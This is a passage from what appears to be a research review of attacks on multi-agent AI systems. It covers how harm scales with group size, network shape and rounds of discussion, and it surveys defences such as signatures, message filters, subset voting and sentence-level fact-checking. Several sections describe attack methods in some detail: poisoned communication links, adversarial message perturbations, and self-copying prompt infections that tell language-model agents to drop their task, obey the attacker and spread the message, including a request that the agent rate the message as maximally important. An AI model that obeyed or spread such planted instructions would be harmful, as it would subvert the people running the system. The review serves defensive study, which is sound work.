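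The attacker poisoned the links by adding 212 harmful examples to the training data, about 10% of the total. This attacker could not change the models, the links or the training method. A stronger attacker who controlled the training of the links could raise the average score to 76.9. In the system with two experts, poisoning lowered accuracy on a mathematics test by 45 points, which a developer could notice. In the two-agent system, accuracy fell by only 1.4 points, so an ordinary performance check would probably have missed the attack.

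In both attacks, every agent sends what it normally would and the fault lies in the channel, so neither is a malicious communication in the strict sense. In *Out of Sight, Not Out of Mind*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to a communication perturbation. Four agents, mainly running on Qwen3-4B, passed their internal states along a chain, and the attacker altered those states on the way. The attacker needed access to the system's internals, which they might gain by breaking into the servers that run it. They also had recordings of internal states from normal and attacked runs.

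Without an attack, the four agents solved 87.0% of a set of school mathematics problems. Hostile text given to a single agent reduced this to between 21.3% and 35.0%, and the most damaging alteration reduced it to 2.7%, the lowest accuracy found in a search over many settings. Other ways of calculating the alteration did much less harm, and one left accuracy slightly above normal. None of the alterations put hostile text into the system while it was running, so someone reading the agents' prompts and messages would have found nothing suspicious.

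## How the harm changes with the size and shape of the group

Most of the groups described so far had between two and ten members, and it isn't obvious whether larger ones would be safer. An extra honest agent can correct a liar, but it can also believe the lie and repeat it. The answer depends on what "larger" means, because four quantities can change:

- the number of honest agents
- the share of agents that are malicious
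- who hears whom
- the number of rounds in which agents exchange messages

Experiments often change the number of agents, the malicious share and the number of links together. Adding five honest agents to a pair that contains one attacker cuts the malicious share from a half to a seventh and, if every agent talks to every other, raises the number of links from 1 to 21. Other kinds of scale, such as how much of a victim's input the attacker controls or how far ahead a Go program searches, concern a single victim. The attack at the 20-car junction also targeted a single victim, altering the messages reaching one car at a time.

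### One altered message among many honest ones

Tu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication*, measured how much damage one bad message does as more honest agents join. Their agents are cars or drones that observe the same scene from different positions and try to find the objects in it:

1. Each agent i runs its sensor data xᵢ through a network to get a feature map mᵢ = F(xᵢ), a grid of numbers that summarises what it has seen.
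2. It sends this map to the other agents.
3. Each receiver combines the maps and outputs boxes around the objects it detects, Z = G(m₁, …, m_N).

The attacker is one of the agents, and sends mᵢ + δ instead of mᵢ. No number in δ is larger than 0.1, so the altered map is hard to tell from an unaltered one. The attacker uses the gradients of the receiver's network to search for a δ that makes the receiver less confident about objects it had detected and more confident about objects that don't exist. The altered map is therefore a malicious communication and an engineered adversarial example.

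For the cars, the researchers took laser scans from real drives and simulated what the sensors on other vehicles in the scene would have recorded. They scored the detections from 0 to 100, counting a box as correct only if it closely matched the true one.

| Agents, including one attacker | Score without the attack | Score with the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.2 | 7.6 |
| 4 | 89.9 | 52.3 |
| 6 | 92.9 | 76.2 |

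The attack lowered the performance of a pair by 75 points and that of a group of six by only 17. Honest messages weaken the attack because the receiver averages all the messages it gets, so each one has less weight as more arrive. Random noise of the same size had no effect, so the attack depended on the choice of δ.

The benefit of dilution depends on how the receiver combines the maps. When Tu and colleagues replaced the cars' usual method with a simpler average, six agents scored 41.8 under attack. With a median in place of the mean, six agents scored 86.3 under attack but lost about two points without an attack. In the drone task, the score under attack rose from less than 1 with two agents to about 14 with six, so one attacker still made five honest drones nearly useless.

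These figures also assume that the attacker has the receiver's network. An attacker who trained a substitute network in the ordinary way barely affected a pair of cars, which scored 81.3. A better substitute, trained to produce maps like those the attacker had intercepted, lowered the score to 72.5. The attack was therefore fairly weak without the receiver's network, even before dilution.

#### Number and share

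Tests with several attackers help to separate the effect of the number of honest agents from that of the malicious share. When half the cars were malicious and planned their messages together, larger groups still did better, scoring 7.6 with two cars, 28.3 with four and 35.1 with six. This may be because one of the honest views is the receiver's own. In a pair, the only message it gets is hostile, while in a group of six, two of the five messages are honest.

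Attackers did much more harm when they coordinated. Three attackers among six cars reduced the score to 35.1 when they planned together, and to 51.6 when each ignored the others. Collusion had a similar effect in the *MADBench* debates.

A defence that works against one attacker may also fail against more. Tu and colleagues trained groups of four cars on altered messages. Groups trained against one attacker scored 90.0 with one attacker present but 75.3 with three, compared with 88.5 for groups trained against three.

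### What repetition does to a lie

The cars exchange one set of messages for each scene. In a debate, agents receive each other's answers and respond again, so a lying agent can try again to mislead the others in every round.

The simplest description of this process is the DeGroot model, in which each agent replaces its opinion with a weighted average of the opinions it hears. *Boundary-Value Friedkin-Johnsen Dynamics and Influence-Based Centralities on Networks* (2026) writes it as v(t + 1) = W · v(t), where v lists the agents' opinions and W contains the weights.

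Suppose an opinion of 1 is the truth and 0 is a lie. All the honest agents start at 1 and, in every round, adopt the plain average of the whole group's opinions. One agent never moves from 0. In a group of N, each round multiplies the honest agents' distance from the lie by (N − 1)/N, so after t rounds the remaining distance is

d(t) = (1 − 1/N)ᵗ

With ten agents, 0.9²⁰ = 12% of the distance is left after 20 rounds. With a hundred agents, 0.99²⁰ = 82% is left.

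Both groups end up believing the lie, but the larger one takes longer. Ten agents close half the distance to the lie in about 7 rounds, while a hundred take 69. If ten of the hundred agents never move, the multiplier is 0.9 again and 12% of the distance is left after 20 rounds. In this model, the harm depends only on the share of malicious agents and the number of rounds. A designer who tested a large group for two or three rounds could therefore greatly underestimate the risk.

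### When one stubborn agent takes over

Real agents don't give up their opinions this readily. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, apply the Friedkin-Johnsen model, which sociologists developed to describe how people influence one another. It adds an attachment to one's first opinion:

bᵢ(t + 1) = γ · sᵢ + (1 − γ) · [ α · bᵢ(t) + (1 − α) · Σ wᵢⱼ · bⱼ(t) ], summed over the agents j that i hears

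Here bᵢ(t) is agent i's opinion in round t, written as a probability for each possible answer. The agent's initial opinion is sᵢ, and γ (used for a discount earlier) is now its attachment to that opinion. The number α sets how much of its current opinion the agent keeps, and wᵢⱼ is the share of its attention that goes to agent j.

If honest agents have no attachment to their first opinions (γ = 0), a single attacker that never changes its opinion eventually brings every agent connected to it to that opinion, as in the averaging example. This holds for a group of any size, even if the other agents give the attacker's opinion little weight.

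If the honest agents have some attachment, the group settles on a compromise. The outcome depends on

ψ = (1 − γ)(1 − α) / (1 − (1 − γ)α)

which is the weight an honest agent finally gives to other agents' opinions instead of its own first opinion. For example, an agent with γ = 0.2 and α = 0 has ψ = 0.8.

Abedini and colleagues define a takeover as the attacker's opinion making up more than half of the group's final average. The table gives this condition for three positions in a group of N agents, where w is the attention that each agent hearing the attacker gives it. In a star, one central agent (the hub) talks to all the others, and they talk only to it. The last two columns apply the paper's formulas with ψ = 0.8 and attention divided equally.

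| Attacker's position | The attacker takes over if | Its share with 6 agents | Its share with 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | ψ > (N − 2) / (2(N − 1)) | 83% | 80% |
| Any place in a fully connected group | w > (N − 2)(1 − ψ) / (Nψ) | 54% | 5% |
| Edge of a star | w > (N − 2)(1 − ψ²) / (2ψ + (N − 2)ψ²) | 40% | 3% |

Adding honest agents reduces the influence of an attacker that has to compete for attention. It hardly affects an attacker at the hub, because the other agents hear only the attacker. It can also fail to protect a fully connected group if the attacker is unusually persuasive. With ψ = 0.8, an attacker that holds more than a quarter of everyone's attention takes over a group of any size.

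#### How well the model fits

According to Abedini, quoted in idw's *When Stubbornness Becomes a Security Problem* (2026), earlier work compared only the first and last rounds of a discussion. The new study followed the rounds in between. Groups of language-model agents discussed 100 common-sense questions and 100 about choosing a software tool. One agent was assigned a wrong answer to defend, and all the agents stated their probabilities after every round.

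For the six models tested, the equation accounted for 85% to 98% of the variation in these probabilities. When the researchers fitted it to the early rounds and used it to predict rounds 8 to 10, it accounted for 77% to 97%. Predicting those later rounds is easier than it sounds, because opinions had usually settled within ten rounds.

The effect of the attacker's position is better evidence for the model, because the results follow the predicted order. In groups of six, an attacker at the hub of a star network turned 65% of initially correct agents to wrong answers, compared with 33% in a fully connected group and 24% when the attacker was at the edge of the star. These figures cover only questions that all the honest agents got right when there was no attacker.

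A star is especially dangerous only if the attacker can compromise the hub. If each of the six agents is equally likely to be compromised, these figures give an average of 65%/6 + 24% × 5/6 = 31% for the star, about the same as for the fully connected group.

Going from four to eight agents generally reduced the attacker's success, though less so at the hub. This range is narrow, and the predictions for hundreds of agents remain theoretical. The choice of model mattered about as much as the structure. In one set of tests, averaged over the three positions, the attacker turned 9% of agents running on GPT-OSS-120B and 49% on the much smaller Ministral-3-14B.

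Attachment to first opinions can also protect a group with no liar. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found that four language models each distorted opinions in a characteristic way when passing them on. Over repeated rounds, these distortions led easily persuaded groups to a confident but wrong consensus, while groups more attached to their first opinions moved much less. But too much attachment would stop agents from learning from one another.

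### Messages that copy themselves

In the averaging model, an agent that is halfway persuaded passes on a weaker version of the lie, but a message that gets its readers to repeat it exactly does not weaken, and every reader becomes a new source.

Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Smith*, describe this with an equation from the study of epidemics. In each round, the agents form random pairs, in which one asks a question and the other answers. An infected questioner infects a healthy partner with probability β, and each infected agent recovers with probability ρ. If c is the infected share of a large group, it changes at the rate

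dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − ρc

The first term is halved because only half the agents ask questions in any round. When c is small, new infections outnumber recoveries only if β > 2ρ. If so, the infected share approaches 1 − 2ρ/β; otherwise, the infection dies out. With β = 0.8, for example, 75% of agents end up infected when the recovery rate ρ is 0.1, but none do when it rises to 0.4.

The threshold for an outbreak does not depend on the size of the group, N. Size affects only how long the outbreak takes, which grows with the logarithm of N. If every contact infects and nobody recovers, an infection that starts with one agent takes only about 14 more rounds to reach a billion agents than to reach a million. Adding uninfected agents to dilute the attackers offers almost no protection here, because each agent that gets infected becomes another attacker.

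#### The simulations of 2024

Gu and colleagues simulated agents that ran on LLaVA-1.5, an early model that handles both images and text. Each agent kept an album of recent images and showed one to its partner in every conversation. The attacker made small changes to an image so that agents would choose it from the album, show it to others and write harmful text.

When one agent among 256 was infected at the start, more than 80% of the agents wrote the harmful text in round 16 and about 98% in round 24. The image also spread to nearly every agent in a group where half ran on a different model, though the attacker had designed it for both models. Agents recovered faster when they kept only two images instead of ten, because the bad image dropped out of their albums sooner. As the equation predicts, faster recovery reduced the harm, and the share of agents writing the harmful text in round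 16 fell from 78–90% to 44–56%.

The paper is best known for reporting that a single image can infect a million agents. To save computing time, however, the simulation started with that image in 1,024 albums instead of one. Nearly all the agents were infected before round 32. The equation suggests that starting from a single agent would have added at least 14 rounds, which is not much, but the simulation did not test whether the infection would survive those early rounds.

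Malicious text did not infect any agents in these simulations, but later that year *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) reported text that spread among agents running on GPT-4o. The message instructed each agent to abandon its task, do what the attacker wanted and repeat the whole message. It was planted in one resident of a simulated town where residents talked in random pairs. Infecting everyone took 4.7 turns on average with 10 residents and about 10.7 with 50, so a town five times as large took a little over twice as long.

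The infection lasted only if agents remembered the malicious message. Each agent recalled three memories at a time, and GPT-4o helped choose them by rating their importance from 1 to 10. It gave the message an average rating of 1.94, and the infection died out after three turns. When the message included a request to rate it 10, GPT-4o did so, and the infection spread to every agent.

Lee and Tiwari also tested a row of office assistants, each working on what the previous ones had produced. The attack succeeded about 20% less often when assistants saw only part of the message history than when they all saw the whole history. With a partial history, one assistant that ignores the malicious message can stop it from reaching the rest.

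#### Later estimates

Models have improved much since 2024, but more recent estimates still put them above the threshold. *AgentWorm* (2026) measured how often a self-copying attack succeeded on newer agents, then projected how far it would spread if each agent had five contacts per cycle. Even if operators found and cleaned half of the infected agents in every cycle, between 37% and 58% would remain infected, depending on the model. These figures are calculated, not observed in an outbreak, and they assume that all agents are equally well connected and that the attack works as well throughout the network as it did in the tests.

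*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) uses a simpler threshold,

R = k · p

where k is the number of agents that read each message and p is the chance that a reader obeys it and passes it on. An outbreak grows if R is above 1. If p is 0.12, a private message to one reader gives R = 0.12, but a post that 11 other agents read gives R = 1.32. By this estimate, even the most resistant current model in the study's comparison would pass the threshold on a public forum with more than ten agents.

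Adding agents to such a forum makes an outbreak more likely rather than diluting the harm. However, the study takes p from tests of whether a model obeys a planted instruction. An agent might obey the instruction without passing it on, so the true threshold could be higher than ten agents.

### Chains, stars and hierarchies

*NetSafe* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared five network shapes. Each network had six agents running on GPT-4o-mini, one of which spread misinformation. The agents answered once on their own and then nine more times after reading their neighbours' messages. The table gives the honest agents' accuracy, in per cent, on the first and last turns.

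| Shape | Checking facts | Common-sense questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 93.5 → 84.2 | 64.9 → 65.4 | 86.6 → 83.7 |
| Ring | 93.9 → 78.2 | 63.9 → 61.4 | 87.1 → 83.9 |
| Binary tree | 93.9 → 75.0 | 63.2 → 57.5 | 87.6 → 83.0 |
| Star | 95.0 → 66.8 | 64.1 → 53.5 | 86.7 → 84.8 |
| Fully connected | 94.1 → 80.4 | 63.6 → 58.3 | 87.1 → 85.8 |

The group's shape made a large difference on facts but almost none on mathematics, perhaps because an agent can check a calculation for itself. Yu and colleagues conclude that highly connected groups are more vulnerable, but their results only partly support this. The fully connected group had the most links, but it did better than the ring, the tree and the star on facts, and did best of all the groups on mathematics. The star's poor results on the first two tasks fit better with the idea that routing most messages through one agent is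 risky.

Accuracy usually fell over the ten turns, but the agents resisted far better than simple averaging would predict. In a fully connected group of six averaging agents, the honest ones would be closer to the lie than to the truth after four exchanges. The honest agents tested were still right on 80% of the facts after nine. The groups also resisted attackers that spread prejudice or harmful content, so the group's shape mattered mainly for plausible falsehoods.

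In the series that Yu and colleagues highlight, accuracy fell from 75.0% to 74.9% and then 71.1% as the group gained honest agents. They call this group a star, but the 75.0% matches their result for the tree. Either way, the decline conflicts with Abedini and colleagues' finding that going from four to eight agents helped, so adding honest agents doesn't reliably dilute the harm, even in small groups.

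#### Why a chain can be both safest and weakest

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) got a very different result for chains. They made one agent faulty in each of six existing systems, either by rewriting its instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or by inserting errors into its messages. Performance fell by an average of 23.7% in chains, 10.5% in flat groups (where all the agents talk to one another) and 5.5% in hierarchies.

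The two studies measured different things. In *NetSafe*, all the agents answered the same question, and a chain kept the false claim from reaching most of them. Huang and colleagues tested systems in which the agents did different parts of a job, and they scored only the final product. If the agent that writes the code makes mistakes, the agents after it in the chain inherit them. A chain therefore slows the spread of a false claim but makes the result depend on every agent.

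In the hierarchies, a senior agent compared answers from several others, so it could often reject a bad one. The robot teams that reported to a central planner were probably safer for a similar reason. The agent in charge was honest in both cases, and Abedini and colleagues found the worst results when the agent in charge was dishonest.

The advantage of hierarchies may also be smaller than it appears from these averages. The systems had between two and five agents, and the faulty agent's job differed between systems. Two of the six systems could only write code, the task where faulty agents did the most damage, and neither was a hierarchy. The inserted errors sometimes improved performance, by up to 12.1% in a debate system that judged the quality of text, so a change of a few per cent is hard to interpret.

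#### No shape is safest everywhere

*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) tested how often groups of agents carried out harmful tasks when arranged in a chain, a star or a mesh, in which all agents are connected. On one set of computer tasks, a single agent completed 4.5%, compared with 9.1% for the star, 13.6% for the mesh and 15.9% for the chain. On a set of browser tasks, the mesh completed fewer harmful tasks than a single agent, which completed 10.0%, and refused 78% at the planning stage. On a set of coding tasks, the chain rarely refused at that stage and completed 42.5%.

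Each shape's effect varied more across settings than the researchers had expected. In a LessWrong post about *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, they write that they still can't fully explain why, and they recommend testing each system as a whole. That advice seems right, given how much the results in the other studies depended on the task and on which agents were compromised.

### More than two sides

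Nearly all of these experiments have two sides, with attackers on one and victims who share an aim on the other. In a market or on a public road, every agent may have its own aim. Very few results cover such settings, and no experiment seems to have measured how the harm changes as the number of competing sides grows. Peng and colleagues added neutral units to StarCraft II that acted as a third party, but these units attacked a single team. Schroeder de Witt describes research on the security of interacting agents as neglected and scattered across several fields.

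The closest recent work is *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, which describes how agents working correctly can amplify what one compromised agent writes. For example, a false post might persuade a few traders to sell, and others might then sell because the price is falling. The falling price is real, so for these later sellers the attack resembles a natural adversarial example more than a lie. The comparison with past market crashes makes such amplification plausible, but it does not show how the damage depends on the number of traders.

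The guarantee that an equilibrium policy gives in a two-player zero-sum game can also fail with three players, because two of them can work together against the third. Suppose three players each choose heads or tails, and anyone who differs from both of the others pays each of them 1. If all three choose at random, they are in equilibrium, since nobody can gain by changing only their own policy, and each averages 0. But if two of them agree always to choose heads, the third, still choosing at random, differs from them half the time and loses an average of 1 per game.

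More sides might also help the victims, because rival attackers could get in each other's way. The uncoordinated attackers among the cars and in the debates did less harm than coordinated ones, but they were not rivals, so this remains a guess.

### The evidence by quantity

| Setting | Quantity varied | Effect on the harm | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars sharing feature maps (Tu and colleagues) | Honest agents, from 1 to 5, with one attacker | Falls sharply | Good for a single exchange of messages |
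| Cars sharing feature maps (Tu and colleagues) | Attackers, from 1 to 3 in a group of six | Rises, especially if they coordinate | Good, but from one task |
| Language-model discussions | Total agents, with one attacker | Usually falls from 4 to 8 agents (Abedini and colleagues), but rose slightly in one series (Yu and colleagues) | Mixed, and untested in large groups |
| Averaging model | Rounds | Rises until everyone believes the lie; more honest agents only delay this | Proved for agents with no attachment to their first opinion |
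| Language-model discussions (Yu and colleagues) | Turns, from 1 to 10 | Usually rises | Moderate; one older model and six agents |
| Self-copying text in random pairs (Lee and Tiwari) | Total agents, from 10 to 50 | Everyone is still infected, but later | Moderate for models from 2024 |
| Public forum (*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*) | Readers of each message | Rises, with a threshold | Weak; a calculation from other tests |
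| Star network (Abedini and colleagues) | Attacker's position | Much greater at the hub than at the edge | Strong in small groups; theory and tests agree |
| Chains, stars, meshes and hierarchies | Shape of the group | No consistent order | Several studies, which disagree |
| Markets and other groups with many aims | Number of competing sides | Unknown | Almost none |

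## Defences that limit what a malicious message can do

A designer often can't control a group's size or which members turn hostile, but may still be able to limit the harm any one message can do. The main defences rest on different assumptions. Signatures require that the attacker can't steal a key, consistency filters require that honest agents see overlapping parts of the world, and voting schemes require that most messages are honest. Defences for language-model agents often require that a model can recognise a false statement when it checks one.

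### Proof of origin

A sender computes a digital signature from its message and a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If an interceptor changes even one character, the check fails. An outsider without the secret key also can't pose as a trusted agent. Signing adds little delay. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, signed every message in a system of six language-model agents and found that this added 3 milliseconds per message.

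Signatures and encryption don't stop a legitimate agent from sending false messages. As Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022) note in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, an attacker can hack an agent and alter its messages before the agent sends them.

Paul and Nandy nevertheless report that signing, together with a record of which agents had contributed to each message, cut the success rate of attacks through messages between agents from 31% to 2.8%. This is hard to explain, because by their own account signing stops only three of the four attacks in that group. The fourth, which uses long messages to push the receiver's instructions out of its context, succeeded 28% of the time without the defence, so the average would be 7% even if signing had eliminated the other three. In one of those three, a compromised agent also puts instructions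 in its own output, which it would presumably sign.

### Comparing a message with other evidence

A receiver can also ask whether a message fits what it already knows. Mitchell, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation*, built a filter on the fact that agents close to each other tend to observe similar things. A Gaussian process, a statistical model of how values vary from place to place, learns how closely two agents' messages should agree given their positions. The receiver then compares three explanations for each message:

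1. The sender is telling the truth, so its message should agree with those of its neighbours as closely as usual.
2. The sender is telling a plausible lie. The message describes something an agent could have seen, but is unrelated to what is around the sender.
3. The sender is telling an implausible lie, which could be almost anything.

Bayes' rule gives the probability of the first explanation, and the receiver multiplies the message by this probability before combining it with the others.

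Suppose each message is a single number with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and messages from neighbouring agents have a correlation of 0.9. The receiver observed 1.0 itself and is initially 95% sure that its neighbour is honest. An honest neighbour's report should then follow a bell curve centred on 0.9 with a variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, while a plausible lie follows the original curve centred on 0. If the neighbour reports 0.8, the probability that it is honest rises to 98%. If it reports −1.0, the probability falls to 0.5%, although −1.0 is an unremarkable value by itself. But if the sender is so far away that the correlation is only 0.2, a report of −1.0 still leaves the probability at 94%, so the filter can do little about lies concerning things that only the liar can see.

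Mitchell and colleagues tested the filter on six agents, one of which could be dishonest. Each agent saw a small part of a picture and had to decide whether the picture showed an aeroplane or a car, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Dishonest agent | What it knew about the filter | Accuracy without the filter | Accuracy with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 75.0% | 76.2% |
| Faulty, with no aim | Nothing | 74.2% | 74.6% |
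| Naive | Nothing | 50.2% | 75.2% |
| Cautious | That there might be one | 54.9% | 73.5% |
| Omniscient | Everything | 50.2% | 63.5% |

Without a filter to learn about, the omniscient attacker is the same as the naive one. The filter didn't hurt performance when everyone was honest. It stopped nearly all the harm from attackers that didn't know how it worked, but only about half the harm from the omniscient attacker. A simpler filter that judged each message by itself did much worse against an attacker trained to beat it, with an accuracy of 54.0%.

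The filter also needs an upper limit on the number of liars. In groups of eight, a filter that allowed for one liar was right 76.8% of the time when there was one and 57.8% when there were two. A filter that allowed for three was right 70.7% of the time with three liars and 75.1% with one. It therefore seems better to set the limit too high than too low.

The researchers then tested the filter against the selfish newcomer from Blumenkamp and Prorok's coverage task. After 58 steps, an all-honest team covered 72% of the map without the filter and 70% with it. A newcomer that didn't know about the filter reduced coverage to 45% without the filter and 65% with it. When the newcomer was trained against the filter, the team covered 57%. A much simpler defence, which takes the median of the messages instead of their sum, reduced an all-honest team's coverage to 51%, barely above the 46% it covered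 with no communication.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that no filter can stop every attacker without affecting honest messages, because a capable attacker can make its messages as similar to honest ones as it needs to. They suggest judging a filter by the damage from the strongest attack that gets past it, which seems right.

Later methods rely more on the receiver's own experience. In Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense*, a receiver that has already searched a spot and found nothing can discount a message saying that the target is there. It gives each possible action a the score

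score(a) = own(a) + Σ wⱼ · adviceⱼ(a), summed over the messages j

where own(a) depends on what the receiver has seen, adviceⱼ(a) is how strongly message j favours the action, and wⱼ is a weight between 0 and 1. A separate network sets the weights. It learned from about 300,000 examples, in which a message counted as reliable if it favoured the action the receiver would most likely have chosen without an attack.

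In three tasks, teams of five using this method did better overall than undefended teams and teams using two other defences, and they did not do noticeably worse without an attack. Three of the four attacks searched for messages that would make the receiver's best action less likely, but none of the attackers learned over many games how to earn a high weight. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that reliability is hard to judge when a message contains information nobody else has.

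In *Robust Multi-agent Communication via Multi-view Message Certification*, Yuan, Jiang and colleagues (2023) object that many defences assume an attacker can reach only a limited number of channels. Their method treats the messages as several views of the same situation and trains agents so that their estimates of each action's value have a guaranteed lower bound.

### Voting over subsets of messages

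Sun and colleagues do assume a limit on the number of malicious messages, but those messages can say anything at all. Their ablated message ensemble works as follows:

1. During training, the agent learns to act on its own observations and k randomly chosen messages, with no attacker present.
2. Once in use, it forms every possible subset of k messages from those it receives, and works out which action it would take for each subset.
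3. If the actions are numbers, such as a speed or a steering angle, it takes the median. If they come from a fixed list, it takes the one with the most votes.

With M messages, of which C are malicious, there are (M choose k) subsets, and (M − C choose k) of them are clean, meaning that they contain no malicious message. For ten messages with two malicious, the share of clean pairs is

(8/10) × (7/9) = 28/45 = 62%

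Adding a third message to each subset multiplies this by 6/8, which gives 56/120 = 47%, so most subsets are clean when they are pairs but not when they are triples.

| Messages per subset | Subsets | Clean subsets, with two malicious messages | Most malicious messages that leave a clean majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 (80%) | 4 |
| 2 | 45 | 28 (62%) | 2 |
| 3 | 120 | 56 (47%) | 1 |
| 4 | 210 | 70 (33%) | 1 |
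| 5 | 252 | 56 (22%) | 0 |

A clean majority is enough to protect the median. With pairs there are 45 proposed actions, so the median is the 23rd in order, with 22 actions on each side. It can't be higher or lower than all 28 actions from clean pairs, because 28 actions can't fit on one side. The chosen action therefore lies between two actions from clean pairs, whatever the attacker sends.

A vote needs a stronger condition. If the 28 clean pairs split 10, 9 and 9 among three actions and the other 17 pairs all vote for a fourth, the fourth wins even though most pairs are clean. The receiver can rule this out only if the winner has at least 18 votes, since at least one must then come from a clean pair. It can check this at every step without knowing which messages are malicious, as long as its limit on their number is correct. With triples, the winner would need 65 votes, more than the 56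 clean triples could provide.

#### What the guarantee leaves open

An action that lies between two good ones may not be good. Suppose a parked lorry blocks the road, and half of the clean pairs give a steering angle of 20 degrees left and half give 20 degrees right. If the 17 pairs that aren't clean give straight ahead, the median is straight ahead, and the car hits the lorry even though the guarantee holds.

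Sun and colleagues therefore also limit the loss of long-term reward. With numerical actions, an attack can put the ensemble's expected total at most

(ε_R + γ · V_max · ε_P) / (1 − γ)

below what the agent would get from random clean subsets. Here ε_R is the largest difference in immediate reward between actions in the permitted range, ε_P is the largest total difference in the probabilities of what happens next, γ is the discount and V_max is the largest possible total. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, V_max is 100. An ε_P of only 0.01 then allows a loss of 99, which is almost everything. For actions from a fixed list, the total is at least the worst that the agent could get with clean subsets, provided that the winner has enough votes at every step.

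The defence did better in experiments than these limits suggest. When the ensemble used pairs of messages, teams of nine or ten did about as well with one or two malicious messages as with none, even when the attacker had learned to minimise the victim's reward. With three malicious messages, which the guarantee doesn't cover, the ensemble still did better than both an undefended agent and one trained against attacks. Those two sometimes did worse than an agent that received no messages.

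#### What small subsets cost

An agent that acts on two messages at a time can't combine facts from three senders. The ensemble can also lose a true report that no other sender can confirm, because it handles the report the same way as a lie. If only one of ten senders has seen an ambulance, its message appears in 9 of the 45 pairs, and the other 36 may well outvote them.

Studies disagree about how much this matters. Yu and colleagues found that the ensemble performed badly when there was no attack, which they attribute to its reliance on consensus. In one of their tasks, each agent knew where its own treasure was but needed another agent to collect it. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training*, found no such drop in performance in four other tasks. They compared the ensemble with the message reconstruction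 of Xue and colleagues and with their own method, DMAC. The table averages their results over the four tasks for one of the two communication systems they tested.

| Defence | Success without an attack | Success against a learned attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 35% |
| Message reconstruction | 86% | 40% |
| Message ensemble | 88% | 43% |
| DMAC | 89% | 65% |

DMAC trains an adversary to find and cut a team's most important channels, then retrains the team without them, so that the agents learn to spread their communication more evenly. In the original teams, about 30% of the channels carried nearly 70% of the communication, so an attacker could do a lot of damage through a few of them. Retraining seems to reduce the harm from malicious messages without inspecting messages to detect them. However, Ma and colleagues describe the retrained team as facing "the same attack", so it is unclear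 whether they trained a new attacker against it. The ensemble's weak result doesn't contradict its guarantee, which doesn't cover cases with too many malicious messages or too little agreement among honest ones.

### Agreement among unreliable computers

Long before there were teams of learning agents, computer scientists studied groups in which some members send false messages. A component has a Byzantine fault if it can behave in any way, including sending different false messages to different receivers. Lamport, Shostak and Pease proved in 1982 that, without signed messages, non-faulty computers are guaranteed to reach agreement only if fewer than a third of all the computers are faulty.

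Three computers can't reliably agree on an order if one of them is faulty. Suppose computer A sends an order to B and C. B receives "go", but C reports that it received "wait". Either A sent two different orders or C is lying, and B can't tell which. Because C might be the liar, B has to obey A and go. But if A is the liar, C is in the same position as B and has to obey its own order to wait, so the two honest computers disagree.

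Signatures remove this limit. C can't forge A's signature on an order to wait, so if B receives both orders signed by A, A must be faulty. B and C can then both follow a default rule. As long as messages arrive on time, the honest computers can reach agreement no matter how many of the others are faulty.

The message ensemble can tolerate almost half the messages being malicious, even without these signed exchanges, because it solves an easier problem, in which each receiver's decision doesn't have to match anyone else's. At a crossing, a liar could send different messages to two cars, and each might decide to go because at least one clean subset of its messages supported going. The cars could then collide even though the guarantee held for both.

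Some classical assumptions also apply to learned agents. Both theories need a limit on the number of agents that send false messages, and an attacker must not be able to pose as several senders. An operator can enforce the second condition by controlling which agents can join and giving each one a key.

Other assumptions carry over less well. In the classical problem, honest computers all follow the same correct program, so any departure from it is a fault, but honest learned agents see different things and make mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues point out that related methods for robots require enough redundant connections and aim to agree on a specific value, which a learned team may never need to estimate.

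The limit on the number of faulty agents is also doubtful for language-model agents. If ten agents run on the same model, a text that misleads one may mislead them all, so a defence designed to tolerate two faulty agents may have to handle ten. A self-copying message can also increase the number during the conversation by turning honest agents into attackers.

### Checking what language-model agents write

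When agents communicate in ordinary text, a defender can correct a false statement instead of discarding the whole message. Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification*, do this after each round of a discussion:

1. A language model marks every sentence in an agent's message as true or false and states its confidence. It also writes a correction for each false sentence.
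2. The agent's suspicion score is the sum of the confidences for its false sentences.
3. If the score passes a threshold, the other agents receive the message with the corrections added, and the final vote excludes the suspicious agent.

In one example, the question was why a heavy metal band needed electricity at a stadium. The correct answer was "concert", but a malicious agent argued for "building". The checker accepted the first two sentences of the agent's argument, about the power supply, and rejected the conclusion with a confidence of only 0.4. Luo and colleagues note that language models are often less confident when they identify a falsehood than when they confirm a truth.

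Two of the five agents in the tests were malicious and coordinated their arguments. Averaged over three sets of questions and three models, the defence raised the share of correct group answers from 30% to 70%. The share was 42% without the corrections and 63% without the exclusion from voting, so most of the improvement came from the corrections.

These gains may come partly from adding another capable agent, because a model that can correct the false sentences can often answer the question itself. Comparing the group with the checker alone would show how much the discussion contributed. The defence also doubled the amount of text the models processed. The main experiments included neither an all-honest group nor an attacker with information about the checker. The method identified more than 70% of malicious agents, but this figure doesn't measure how often it wrongly flagged honest ones.

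#### Confidence as a warning sign

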